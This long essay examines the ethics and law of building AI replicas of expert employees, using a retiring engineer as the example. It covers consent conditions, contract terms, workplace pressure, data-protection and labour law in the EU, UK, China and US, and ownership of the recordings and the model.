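*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* is less encouraging. It built a twin of each participant from their answers to more than 500 questions. Across 19 studies, the twins' answers correlated only weakly with the real people's, at about 0.2 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match. The twins did little better than a general model with no personal information. Park and colleagues checked for the same fault. Simulations built from demographic facts agreed with a generic simulation on 75 per cent of answers and with the person on only 61 per cent. With interview and survey material added, the simulations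 agreed with the person on 73 per cent and with the generic version on 64. So a twin can answer more like the general model than like the person, and good material reduces this risk.

None of these experiments tested a replica in a skilled job, so Ana shouldn't sign on the strength of them. She can ask for a trial with 40 new questions, including a few where the right answer is to telephone the manufacturer. She writes her answers before she sees anything the replica produces. The employer puts the same questions to the replica and to the general model without her material, and two engineers who know her work compare the three sets of answers without knowing which is which. If they find the replica's answers no closer to Ana's than the general model's are, the employer has no reason to use her name. Ana shouldn't be the only judge, because people who help build an AI agent may trust it too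 much. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) raises this danger for agents built from people's preferences.

With a trial, Ana consents twice, first to building and testing the replica and then, after seeing the results, to its use.

### The minimum conditions for a permissible replica

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who defined digital duplicates, have also proposed conditions for making one. They call their proposal the Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle, and intend it to be acceptable to people with very different moral views. Kozlovski and Makhortykh break it into five parts, which apply to Ana as follows:

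1. **Consent.** She gives informed consent to the creation of the replica and to its continuing use. For Danaher and Nyholm, this means that she knows who is copying her and why, can try the replica before others use it, and can withdraw later. A planned change to its form or use needs fresh consent.
2. **Positive value.** Somebody benefits, at least a little. Helping junior engineers find faults easily qualifies.
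3. **Transparency.** The engineers know that they are dealing with software and not with Ana at a keyboard.
4. **Mitigation.** The people responsible take suitable steps against harm, such as misuse, theft of the files and wrong advice.
5. **No need for the real person.** The replica stays out of situations that call for her presence. It may explain a valve, but it shouldn't give an engineer's appraisal or offer condolences to a colleague's family.

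Danaher and Nyholm's principle sets out conditions under which a replica is permissible. They don't claim that every permissible replica is a good idea, and they don't rule out that a replica which fails one condition might be justified in some other way. Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt that a minimal benefit is enough, given AI's environmental impact and the working conditions of the people who label its data.

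Mitigation is the hardest condition to meet, because anyone with access to a digital file can copy it. According to the summary of John Danaher's interview on the Pondering AI podcast, *Technical Morality with John Danaher*, the risks are hard to contain once a duplicate is in circulation, and he declined to make one of himself.

Tech Policy Press's *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* argues that the principle is essential but not enough, and calls for enforceable legal rights and secure systems for storing the data as well. The objection is fair, because Ana's employer could meet all five conditions in March and be sold in April to a company that wants to offer the replica to its customers. The new owner would be acting wrongly, but Ana would need a contract to stop it.

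### Whether anyone can consent to words they have not heard

A more basic objection is that no contract could be good enough. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask whether a digital duplicate might be something a person cannot truly consent to, just as nobody can truly consent to be a slave. One reason for the worry is that consent has to be informed, and Ana can't know in advance what her replica will say. The other is that a person can't consent to give up everything. Most people think a slavery contract is void even if the person signs it willingly, because it gives up the power to refuse anything afterwards.

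People can usually give valid consent without knowing every detail. A patient agrees to an operation without knowing how it will turn out, and a person who signs a power of attorney authorises letters she will never read. But the surgeon and the attorney have professional duties, they can stop and ask, and a court can hold them to account. A replica has none of these safeguards on its own, so the terms of consent have to compensate for their absence, which they can do in four ways.

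Informed consent depends mostly on keeping the system's scope narrow. Ana can foresee the kinds of answer a system might give about pump seals and some of the ways it could be wrong, but not what it might produce on every subject. Hurshman, Eric Schwitzgebel and their colleagues argue that duplicates should be tools for particular contexts, not general-purpose ones. According to *Beyond Deepfakes* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, the argument came out of a meeting of experts in Singapore.

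An expiry date is useful because the plant will buy new equipment and Ana may change her mind about the old equipment. Regular review shows her a sample of what the replica has produced, so after the first month she has some idea of what she is consenting to. With a right to stop, Ana never gives up the power to refuse, which addresses the comparison with slavery.

These replies don't remove every difficulty, since the replica might give a bad answer tonight that Ana would only see at the next review. It helps if the software presents each answer as a prediction, such as "Based on interviews from 2026, Ana would probably check the seal first", and never writes "I would check the seal first". Colleagues already predict what Ana would do, and nobody thinks they need to be her to do it. On balance, the objection seems right about a permanent and unlimited licence to speak as someone on any subject,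 but it doesn't defeat a two-year agreement about pumps that Ana can end on any working day.

An expert can consent to one small, supervised replica and still think that most replicas should not exist. Dennett agreed to one such replica, and in 2023 he called for a ban on making "counterfeit people", meaning any artificial being that passes for a human.

### The terms, item by item

Here is a version that Ana could bring to her employer. The figures are invented, and she could change any of them.

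| Term | Ana's version |
|---|---|
| Sources | The 30 hours of interviews, except passages she strikes out within 60 days of receiving the transcripts. Her published papers, where the copyright owner agrees. Emails only from threads that she selects. |
| Uses | Written answers about diagnosing faults in the pumps and valves she worked on. No assessment of staff, no marketing, and no training of any other model. |
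| Audiences | Maintenance engineers at two named plants, each with a personal login. No customers, contractors or sister companies. |
| Forbidden topics | Named colleagues, pay, management, politics, and her health and family. If someone asks whether to restart equipment after a safety shutdown, the replica refers them to the engineer on duty. |
| Updating | New sources, a new underlying model or a cloned voice each need her written agreement, after a repeat of the 40-question trial. |
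| Approval of answers | She approves 100 typical answers before launch. Each month she sees 20 more, chosen at random, and every answer that a user has flagged. |
| Payment | Her normal hourly rate for interviews, testing and review, plus an annual fee for as long as the replica runs. |
| Duration | Two years from launch. The replica then stops unless both sides sign a renewal. |
| Withdrawal | She can stop it at any time without giving a reason. The employer switches it off within two working days, deletes what it can within 30, and gives her a written list of anything that remains. She keeps the money she has earned. |
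| Death | The employer switches it off as soon as it learns of her death, unless she has signed separate instructions. |

The restriction on uses has to bind whoever holds the material, as well as the first project. Park and three of his co-authors now have a financial interest in Simile, a company that builds AI simulations of human behaviour, and three of the four co-founded it. Their participants' interviews would be very valuable to the company. But Stanford University holds the data, and the participants consented only to academic research, so Simile can't use the interviews. Ana's employer could be sold or go bankrupt, so her terms should require a buyer to keep the same limits or delete the files.

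Updating is the item builders are most likely to forget. The participants in Park's study gave their interviews in 2024, when the researchers simulated them with GPT-4o. The 2026 analysis ran the same interviews through Claude Opus 5.5, which didn't exist when the participants agreed. The consent form had warned them that the models "may become increasingly powerful over time" and might infer more than was then possible, and the researchers promised to tell them about significant changes affecting their privacy. An employer could likewise swap the model behind Ana's replica without changing her material, and get a replica that infers much more about her.

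If Ana had to approve every answer before an engineer saw it, the replica might save her little time, but if she approved none, engineers would get answers in her name that she had never checked. Reviewing a monthly sample is a compromise, but it can miss rare mistakes, so the table also gives her the flagged answers. The software could mark the answers she has approved so that engineers can tell her judgement from a guess. Over time, the approved answers may cover most of the questions people ask.

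If Ana approves the replica's answers, it may be unclear who is to blame for a wrong one. Methuku and Myakala (2025), in *Digital Doppelgangers*, ask whether the person, the developers or the system itself should be responsible when an AI clone makes a bad decision. The contract can settle most of this for Ana. Her employer should promise to cover any claim that arises from the replica's answers, including those she has approved, because the employer decides how staff use the answers and has the insurance.

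Withdrawal periods vary widely between studies. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* gave participants one month. Park and colleagues accept requests to remove data for 25 years after the study, though only "to the best of our ability". *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates software developers from their recorded sessions with coding agents, has a button at the top of every page that withdraws the participant and deletes their data. If agents are running, the withdrawal still takes effect immediately, and the data is deleted when they finish, within about 25 minutes. After the study ends, participants have to contact the researchers instead. Ana's replica should have a similar button for as long as it runs, because she cares most about being able to stop it answering. Deletion takes longer and is harder to do completely.

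Money can undermine the right to withdraw. If Ana received a large sum at the start and had to repay it on withdrawing, she could afford to stop only if she hadn't spent it. An annual fee avoids this problem. *SWE-WhatIf* followed the right principle, though with a tiny sum, by paying people £3 even if they left early.

### People in the recordings who never agreed

Ana can consent only for herself, not for the colleagues in her emails or the people in her best stories, such as the supervisor who misread a gauge or the contractor who fitted the wrong part. Interviews with a lawyer or doctor would be full of clients or patients who had spoken to them in confidence.

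Ana's colleagues knew that she would read their emails, but that does not mean they agreed to have them used in a replica. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of an AI agent that took part in nine group chats among friends, argues that "presence consent is insufficient for processing consent." The members knew that the agent was in the chat, but the researchers still asked them separately before analysing what they had written. Twelve of roughly 15 to 20 people agreed, and the study reports only data covered by their consent. The researchers used a further procedure for sensitive passages, including a mother's emotional response after the agent reacted to a photograph of her baby.

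Asking everyone who appears in 20 years of Ana's emails for consent is impractical, and under the GDPR it may not be necessary, since consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data. But the employer would still need one of those grounds to use her colleagues' data, and it would normally have to tell them before using it for a new purpose. The rules for health information are stricter, and in many places the rules on professional secrecy are stricter still, because a doctor's consent to being modelled does not release the patient's secrets.

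Replacing names is the usual remedy. *SWE-WhatIf* replaces each password or other private detail in developers' files with the same placeholder wherever it occurs, so that the material still makes sense. Ana's builder could do the same with people, always calling one supervisor "Supervisor A". Replacing names works poorly in a small workplace, where everyone remembers who was on shift during the 2014 shutdown. Park and colleagues also replaced their participants' names, but still told them that complete anonymity was hard to achieve.

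It is safer to keep other people out of the replica's sources from the start. Ana can tell the interviewer what the gauge showed, what someone might wrongly conclude from it and what she did next, without mentioning the supervisor. She could retell the decisions in most of her emails the same way and leave the threads out of the sources. A doctor can work through invented cases instead of real ones. Before launch, someone should check that the builder hasn't missed anything by asking the replica questions that invite it to name colleagues, such as who caused the shutdown or whom Ana trusted least.

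### Promises a builder cannot keep

Ana may be willing to talk about a repair her managers put off, provided they never hear the recording while she is alive. An interviewer who wants the story will be inclined to promise this. The case of Boston College in the United States shows the risk of making such a promise.

Between 2001 and 2006, Boston College's Belfast Project interviewed former republican and loyalist paramilitaries about their part in the conflict in Northern Ireland. Some described serious crimes. The journalist Ed Moloney directed the project, and the college kept the tapes in its library. Participants signed an agreement that nobody would have access to their interviews before their death without their written approval. Under its contract with Moloney, the college would protect the interviews only to the extent that American law allowed, but the form that participants signed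 left out this limit.

In 2010 Moloney published a book based on interviews with two participants who had since died. In 2011 US prosecutors, acting for the British authorities under a mutual legal assistance treaty, subpoenaed the college for evidence. Police in Northern Ireland were investigating the murder of Jean McConville, a widowed mother of ten whom the IRA had abducted in 1972. Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, who had interviewed the republicans, went to court to stop the release. A federal appeals court rejected their case in 2012, ruling that a promise of confidentiality to research participants could not override a criminal investigation. The college had more success, and in 2013 the same court cut the number of interviews to be handed over from 85 to 11.

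People who had relied on the promise faced serious consequences. Prosecutors charged one alleged participant, Ivor Bell, in 2014, and five years passed before a judge refused to admit the tapes and the court cleared him. Police also arrested the Sinn Féin leader Gerry Adams, who had not taken part, and released him without charge after four days of questioning. The college eventually offered to return the interviews to the people who had given them.

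Ana's secrets are smaller, but her employer would also have to obey a court. If a pump fails and injures someone, investigators may want the recordings, the transcripts, everything the software extracted from them, and the log of each question and answer. An engineer who followed the replica's advice could be a witness. The employer might also have to keep all of this until the case ended, which would delay the deletion Ana is entitled to within 30 days. A supplier that stores the files in another country may receive orders from courts there.

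The agreement should promise only what the employer controls. It could read: "We will keep your recordings confidential unless the law requires us to disclose them. If we receive such a demand, we will tell you before we respond, unless the law forbids it." The interviewer should read this aloud before the first session, since people who have signed a form often remember only the reassuring parts. If Ana has a story that would hurt her or someone else in court, she should talk to a lawyer before she records it.

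## When the employer asks

Ana could bargain over her terms because she could refuse without losing anything. Most people whose employer wants a replica of them are in a weaker position, since the employer also sets their pay, decides on promotions and writes their references. They can feel pressure to agree even if nobody threatens them. The privacy scholar Michael Zimmer described this worry to Fortune (2026) when asked about microchip implants for employees: "yes, it's voluntary, but is my job in jeopardy if I don't?"

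Some workers in China have described the same pressure to write skills. In a May 2026 report by the Shanghai news site Sixth Tone, a Baidu engineer and a finance worker in Sichuan both described skill-writing as voluntary but said it affected promotion or standing. *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) cites industry insiders who say that companies around the world now rank workers by how many AI skills they have. Under such a ranking, anyone who declines to write skills ends up near the bottom. These accounts come from a few people and don't show how common the practice is.

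The risk of agreeing or refusing also depends on a person's stage of life. Suppose Ana's colleague Ben is 34 and hopes to become a team leader next year. Refusing to help build a replica of himself may make him look uncooperative just before the promotion decision, while agreeing may make him easier to replace. Wang Tianyu, a labour law scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says in Luo, Tang and Han's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* that copying a worker's skills adds to the company's assets and may weaken the worker's chances of finding another job. Ana, who is about to stop working, has little to fear from either answer.

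### Xiao Yu and the Meta programme

In April 2026 Chinese media reported that a games company in Shandong province had built an AI worker from the chat logs, documents and working habits of a former human resources specialist, whom the reports called Xiao Yu. The replica answered routine questions, drafted invitations and made simple spreadsheets. According to Ynetnews' *AI 'worker' cloned from real employee sparks backlash*, she had agreed and found the idea "quite amusing". In City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* (2026), a colleague called the replica "a bit dumb".

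Many Chinese internet users objected anyway, and her consent leaves many questions open. She may have given it freely, since a company has less power over someone who is leaving or has left. But neither Ynetnews nor Hou mentions a fee, an end date or a way to withdraw. Being amused by a weak tool is also different from agreeing to a stronger one that a newer model could make from the same files.

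Meta gave its staff no choice at first. In April 2026 it announced the Model Capability Initiative, software that recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the work computers of its US employees and took occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted to use the records to train AI agents in ordinary actions such as choosing from a dropdown menu. The records raise the same problem of consent as a replica does, although they are pooled and would not replicate any one person. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that when an employee asked about opting out, Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, replied that "there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Meta promised not to use the records in performance reviews, but that didn't address the larger fear of losing work to the agents. In the same week the company confirmed that it would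 lay off about 8,000 people, and Bosworth, in a memo, looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work".

In May, employees put up flyers calling Meta an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" (The Next Web, *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs*, 2026). More than 1,800 people eventually signed a petition against the programme. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, so avoiding it for an eight-hour day would have taken 16 pauses. Staff could also ask to be permanently excluded, but Hale thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request (*'We have heard your concerns'*, 2026).

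The petition had won a pause button, but Meta suspended the programme only after one of its engineers discovered that anyone inside the company could open the databases. In WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, a spokesperson said the company had no indication of improper access by employees. The programme was still suspended in mid-September, when Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that participation would be optional if it returned. Meta had not explained whether it had trained any model on the data.

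### The employer's case

Employers have good reasons for wanting to keep what their staff know. When a pump fails at three in the morning and Ana has retired, someone has to work out what she would have known at once. Bratt, an employment lawyer at Gowling WLG, also cites succession planning and productivity. Ana wrote her emails about pumps on paid time, to colleagues, for the plant's benefit. The employer can fairly ask why software may not read them all if a new engineer may do so to learn the job.

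Her refusal would also affect her colleagues. The two or three remaining engineers with long experience would have to answer the questions that used to go to her, on top of their own work. They might value a replica more than the company's directors do.

Some of what Ana knows isn't hers alone, either. A software engineer at a cloud company in Seattle told Luo and colleagues that his team had put its collective experience and security rules into skills that do the first check of new code, and that this did not distil any specific person. If Ana and five colleagues worked out the plant's seal checks over ten years, it would be strange to let any one of them stop the others from writing the checks down.

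These arguments are strong for keeping an employee's know-how but much weaker for keeping a replica of the employee. The plant needs the rule about checking the seal, and a line such as "from an interview with Ana, 2026" is enough to give her credit and let engineers judge the source. Her employer can also reasonably require her to write down procedures and train a successor, because passing on work is part of most jobs.

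Unlike a good handover, a replica offers Ana's probable judgement on faults that nobody has written about. This is the employer's best reason for going beyond a handover, but no experiment described so far has tested whether a replica can predict such judgements in a skilled job.

### The tests in the EU and the UK

An employer in the EU or the UK needs a legal ground for using Ana's personal data, and consent is the obvious one. The UK's version of the GDPR, quoted in Onwurah's *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, defines consent as an indication that is "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". The "freely given" condition is hard to meet at work. In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that employees can rarely give valid consent to their employer. It allowed for exceptions where refusing has no adverse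 consequences, and gave the example of a film crew that wants to record in part of an office. Staff who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere for the day, without penalty.

Ana might fit this exception if her employer settles everything it could use against her before it asks. Ben almost certainly wouldn't while his promotion is undecided. The employer must be able to prove that consent was valid, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Chi Onwurah, a British MP, planned a bill for September 2026 to ban digital twins without explicit consent. It would help people whom technology companies copy without asking, but an employee who agreed under pressure would still have to show that the pressure made the consent invalid.

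The main alternative is legitimate interests, which needs no consent. The employer has to work through a test with three parts, in this order:

1. **Purpose.** It needs a genuine and lawful aim. Keeping the plant running safely after Ana retires easily qualifies.
2. **Necessity.** It must ask whether a less intrusive method would do the job. If a handover and a searchable set of procedures would serve the engineers about as well, the replica fails here.
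3. **Balance.** Ana's interests must not outweigh the aim. The employer considers what she could have expected when she wrote the material, how the replica might harm her and what safeguards it offers. In 2008 she could not have expected that software would one day write new messages in her name.

A tool that takes diagnostic rules from selected technical emails and leaves out Ana's name would have a fair chance of passing the legitimate interests test. A replica that also reproduces how she argues and jokes probably fails on necessity, because those traits aren't needed to repair a pump. Even if the employer passes, Ana can object on grounds relating to her own situation, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Legitimate interests are not enough to justify using emails about her health or trade union membership.

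The employer has to choose its legal basis before it starts. Suppose it asks Ana for consent, she refuses, and it builds the replica from her emails anyway, now relying on legitimate interests. Regulators regard this switch as unfair because Ana never had a real choice. An employer can rely on legitimate interests and still promise Ana a veto, as long as it explains this to her.

Before any of this, the law requires a data protection impact assessment if the plan is likely to create a high risk for people. The employer must describe the system, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, and list the risks and the measures against them. European regulators count the use of vulnerable people's data and the use of new technology as signs of high risk, and they treat employees as vulnerable because of the imbalance of power. Two signs are usually enough to require an assessment, so a replica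 of an employee will normally need one. Where appropriate, the employer should also ask staff or their representatives for their views, which gives Ana's colleagues a chance to raise problems with the emails that mention them.

Meta did not install its software on computers in Europe, but an internal FAQ described by NewsX told employees outside the United States that the software would still capture their chats and emails with American colleagues who had it. The FAQ also said that Meta could not look up or delete one individual's data, because it had separated the records from identifying information. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Reuters that even indirect capture of this kind could break the GDPR.

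### Works councils and collective agreements

Individual consent works poorly when one person's answer changes everyone else's position. If nine engineers hand over their methods, the tenth gains little by refusing. In Carolan's *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (2026), Li Andersson, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, makes a related criticism. She calls privacy a "woefully insufficient" basis for workplace rules, because Meta wants to pool its workers' labour and has little interest in individual workers' behaviour.

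In Germany, staff can elect a works council, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. A system that reads years of someone's messages would probably count. The GDPR lets collective agreements set more specific rules on staff data, but in December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these agreements must still meet the regulation's general requirements. A works council can therefore negotiate limits for everyone, but it can't waive Ana's rights.

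The division suits replicas well. A union or works council is the right body to agree on a tool built from the team's shared practice, since no single engineer should have a veto over it. Ana should still decide for herself about anything that uses her name, voice or manner.

British workers have much less say. IPPR's *Negotiating the future of work surveillance* argues that UK law gives them little scope to influence whether an employer adopts surveillance technology. The government consulted on this until 30 September 2026. Margolis and Drury, of the law firm Littler, describe its three proposals: a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult and negotiate with unions or elected representatives, or guidance alone. Birketts' *New rules for workplace monitoring* points out that even the duty to negotiate would not necessarily require agreement. The government has also kept open the option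 of leaving the law unchanged. The proposals concern monitoring, so they might not cover a replica built from recorded interviews.

The European Parliament voted 451 to 45 in December 2025 for proposals that would limit automated hiring and firing and give staff more say in how employers use such systems. The European Commission told Carolan that it was considering a Quality Jobs Act for late 2026, which might address the same issues.

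### The tests in China

China's Personal Information Protection Law also requires a legal ground for using staff data. One ground is consent, and another covers data that is necessary for managing human resources under lawfully adopted workplace rules or a collective contract. Luo and colleagues give payroll and fulfilling contracts as examples of what the second ground allows, and report intense debate over whether it could cover a replica trained on a former employee's records.

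An employer could argue that passing on knowledge is part of managing staff. The argument is weak once the person has left, because the company no longer has an employee to manage. Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) summarises the view of Song Xiaoran, a lawyer in Beijing, who thinks the argument also fails for current staff because AI training goes beyond normal staff management and so needs explicit authorisation. Lawyers cited by Ynetnews go further and want a separate agreement, with payment, because creating data at work does not entitle the company to copy a person's personality or style.

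Personality rights also apply, whatever legal ground the employer has for using the data. Wang Tianyu argues that a replica may infringe them if the public can recognise a specific person from its voice, image or language style. This would help Li Yao, a former video editor whose old company kept using a clone of her voice, more than Ana, whose phrasing only her colleagues would recognise. Wang Yegang, a law professor in Beijing, told China Daily that a replica also violates these rights if it communicates under a real person's name, voice and identity. On his reading, the employer could avoid much of the risk by leaving Ana's name off the replica.

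These rules are hard for workers to enforce. The lawyer Yu Zehui told Luo and colleagues that the few plaintiffs who win are usually celebrities, and even their compensation often falls far short of their legal costs. Employment law has offered more immediate help with one risk of refusing, which is losing pay or a job. A court in Hangzhou ruled that a company could not use AI as a reason to cut a worker's pay by 40 per cent and dismiss him, and awarded him 261,000 yuan, about $38,300.

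### How little applies in the United States

No general US law requires an employer to have a legal basis for using staff data or to weigh its interests against theirs. Most private employees also work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason, usually including a refusal to help build a replica. Even a state law that requires consent may accept a weak form of it. Illinois requires a written release before a company collects someone's voiceprint, but it accepts a release that employees sign as a condition of employment.

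California has gone further than other states. Its privacy act gives employees of larger companies rights to see and delete some of their data, although the employer doesn't need their consent to collect it. On 1 October 2026 the governor signed several workplace AI laws, described in Tech Times UK's *California Targets AI Bosses With New Laws on Firings, Bathroom Snooping* (2026). The laws bar employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss someone, and limit the use of AI surveillance to recognise emotions or collect neural data. None of this stops a company from turning an engineer's emails into a replica. A bill that would have made employers disclose their use of AI at work died in committee earlier in the year.

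Washington State lawmakers are promoting a Worker Data Privacy Act that would restrict the sale and transfer of workers' data and its use in AI training. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, says employers can now treat staff messages like "scrap metal they can sell to AI labs", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. Until such laws exist, publicity rights may protect Ana's name and voice, but an employer can ask her to sign those rights away in her first-day paperwork.

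Collective action has had more effect. Federal law protects most private employees who act together to improve their working conditions, with or without a union, and the Meta flyers cited that law. The sale of Spirit Airlines' records shows how much a union can add. The airline shut down in May 2026 and agreed to sell Google its former employees' data, including an estimated 100 million emails, for $10 million.

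The flight attendants' union objected and won the terms described in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines’ data to Google* (Smalley, 2026). Google agreed to leave out medical, drug-testing, safety and disciplinary records, to accept an independent assessor chosen together with the union, and never to try to identify anyone in the data. A judge approved the sale in November. Former employees could hardly have negotiated these terms individually. The terms should prevent Google from building a replica of any named flight attendant, but it can still train its models on how the flight attendants worked.

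### Empty advice as resistance

Workers who can't refuse openly can hand over something useless. Within a week of COLLEAGUE.SKILL becoming popular, Deng Xiaoxian, a Chinese AI product manager with a law degree, released a tool called anti-distillation.skill. An employee gives it the document the company has demanded, and it returns a version that looks complete but lacks the real content. It also saves a private copy of the original.

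Hou's newspaper, *China Daily*, tested the tool on advice for journalists. The original advice was to open a feature with a person in a specific scene, whose dialogue, mannerisms or decision would bring out the wider theme. In the tool's version, an opening "can take different forms", depending on the effect the writer wants. This is too vague to be wrong or to teach anyone anything, but a busy manager might well accept it.

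People have long kept knowledge to themselves because it makes them hard to replace, and the tool makes this quick and hard to spot. Hou points out that the more thoroughly people document their work, the easier they are to copy, which gives them a reason to hoard. The colleague who writes the most helpful weekly reports has the most to lose. An employer that collects skills under pressure may therefore get worse material from its best people, and they may stop writing things down.

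The tool is a limited defence because it changes only the documents that an employee hands over, not the chat logs and emails the company already holds. Deng's project drew more than four million views in four days, but views don't show how many people used it. In a plant like Ana's, secretly removing the substance from a safety procedure could injure the next person who follows it, so an open refusal would be far better, if she can risk one. Another developer, whom Luo and colleagues call Lu Cheng, made a less drastic tool. It helps people work out which of their skills are hardest to replace, so that they can give the company the standard procedures and keep the judgement to themselves.

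### What a defensible request looks like

Ana's employer should openly offer her something close to Lu Cheng's division. It should start by agreeing the general rules with the union or elected staff representatives, completing the impact assessment and giving Ana a copy. It should also prepare a real alternative to the replica, with the time and money to carry it out. If the replica is the plant's only plan for her retirement, she will know that everyone she works with needs her to say yes.

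Keeping her answer confidential helps at first, but her manager will eventually notice that there is no replica. It is more reliable to fix everything the employer could withhold before she answers. Her pension, final bonus, leaving date and reference should be in writing before anyone mentions the project. The request should come from someone who has no power over her, and she should have several weeks and paid time with an adviser of her choice. The letter could read:

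> You are retiring in September, and we would like to keep what you know about our pumps and valves available to the engineers. You can choose a replica under your name on the attached terms, help a colleague write a fault-finding guide that won't carry your name, or do only the usual handover. Whichever you choose, you will work your normal paid hours, and the pension, bonus, leaving date and reference we have confirmed will not change. Please send your answer to the union office by 30 April. You don't need to give a reason, and we will not ask again. If you don't choose the replica, we will not build one from your emails, your papers or your colleagues' descriptions of you.

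The last sentence matters most because without it the company could build the replica from the records it already has. The attached terms would be the ones Ana drafted. Ownership of the recordings and the guide still needs a separate agreement.

The same letter wouldn't work for Ben. His employer can't settle his next 30 years in advance, so it shouldn't ask him for a replica under his name. It can instead ask him to contribute to the team's guide, under rules the union has agreed to, and give him the same credit as for any other documentation.

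The employer can also check its process by counting refusals. If it has made this offer to 30 people and none has refused, the staff probably don't believe they can.

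## Settling who owns the recordings, the know-how and the model

Suppose Ana chooses the replica and her employer signs her terms. The terms limit what the company may do with the replica, but they don't settle who owns it. The replica consists of recordings, transcripts, work documents, earlier publications, distilled rules, perhaps tuned parameters, the answers it gives, and Ana's name and voice, and different laws assign these parts to different people. Data protection law still applies, whoever owns a part. The company can own an email, for example, while Ana keeps her right to object to how the company uses the personal data inside.

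No court appears to have decided who owns an expert replica. Deng Xiaoxian, who made the anti-distillation tool, has asked whether a distilled skill belongs to the employee or to the company that stored the data. Lawyers told Hou that China's rules were not designed for AI clones of real people. In the United States, Sarah Tishler of the law firm Beck Reed Riden found no reported case on the narrower question of who owns a trade secret that an AI system generates. Without such rulings, lawyers have to reason from older rules about books, employees and secrets.

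### Recordings and transcripts

A recorded interview can contain three copyrights, in the sound recording, the interviewer's questions and the expert's answers. In the UK, the recording belongs to its producer, the person who arranges for it to be made, which here is the employer. Ana's answers become a literary work as soon as anyone records them, with or without her permission, and she is their author. But the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes the employer the first owner of literary work that an employee produces in the course of employment, unless they have agreed otherwise. Answering questions about pumps on paid time, at the company's request, would probably count.

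In *Stevenson Jordan & Harrison v MacDonald & Evans*, a British case reported in 1952, an accountant at a management consultancy had written a book that drew partly on his lectures to universities and professional societies and partly on a manual for one of the firm's clients. The Court of Appeal decided that the lectures belonged to him and the manual to the firm, because only the manual was part of his job. Ana's conference talks look like the lectures, and interviews that her manager schedules look more like the manual.

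In the United States, the Copyright Office assumes that interviewer and interviewee each own their own words, unless a contract or an employment relationship changes this. Courts have sometimes taken a narrower view. US law protects words only when someone records them "by or under the authority of the author", and in 2000 a federal court in Illinois rejected a prisoner's copyright claim over his unrehearsed answers to a television crew. Employees may not own their words at all, because work within the scope of the job is "made for hire" and the employer counts as its author unless both sides sign a written agreement that says otherwise.

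Ownership of an interview therefore depends partly on when it is recorded. If Ana records the last six sessions after she retires, she will no longer be an employee and will probably own those answers unless she signs them over. Ownership also depends on who asks the questions. FindLaw's *Who Owns Employee Inventions?* explains that a contractor's work doesn't automatically belong to the client. This means an outside builder could own the interviewer's questions and, in the US, a share of the recording. The employer needs a written transfer from the builder as well as an agreement with Ana.

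Whoever owns the copyright in the spoken words usually owns the copyright in the transcript too. In 1900 the House of Lords gave newspaper reporters copyright in their shorthand reports of a politician's speeches, but it did so because of the reporters' skill and labour, and speech-recognition software contributes neither.

### Emails, reports and papers

Ana's employer almost certainly owns the copyright in the emails and reports she wrote for work. Suppliers and customers, or their companies, own the copyright in the messages they sent her. Nobody designed these rules for click logs and screen recordings. Cullen, Li and Li (2025) note in *Labor as Capital* that the work-for-hire rule grew up around tangible products such as reports, and that US law generally gives employees no explicit rights over the data their work generates. In practice, the company that runs the system controls the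 logs.

The same item can also have different owners under different laws. Suppose Ana wrote a small fault-finding program at home and her employer considers it a trade secret. The American lawyer Charles Tait Graves observes that copyright ownership appears to prevail in such a conflict, so Ana would keep the program if it was not made for hire. Her published papers belong to her or to the journals, although an employer that paid her to write them might also have a claim.

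### Rules, parameters and answers

Nobody can hold copyright in Ana's methods, such as the rule that an engineer should check the seal first. The leading US case, *Baker v. Selden* (1880), concerned a book that explained a bookkeeping system and included ruled forms for using it. A rival published similar forms, and the Supreme Court held that copyright in the book gave no exclusive right to the system. US statute now excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from copyright, and the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property requires a similar limit.

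US copyright requires a human author, so the wording of a skill file written by a language model is protected only where a person selected, arranged or rewrote it. The UK's 1988 Act gives copyright in computer-generated works to whoever made the necessary arrangements, though the government has consulted on abolishing that rule. Patents could cover a new device or process that comes up in an interview, and the default rule for them is more favourable to the employee. According to FindLaw, without a written agreement an invention may not belong to the employer unless it hired the person to invent that thing.

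This leaves trade secret law as the employer's main protection for distilled rules and tuned parameters. US law protects information as a trade secret if it has value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. It doesn't require a human creator. Tishler thinks the company that deploys an AI system is the most likely owner of a secret the system generates. She cites John Sprankling, a law professor who argues that the AI system's owner should own the secret, to encourage innovation.

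The company must still identify the secret. In 2023, a federal court in Texas rejected a claim that described the secrets only as things like "machine learning" and "proprietary software". A company with a skill file can print the stolen rule. If it has only fine-tuned parameters, it can show that someone copied the model, but it would struggle to show which parameters contain Ana's method.

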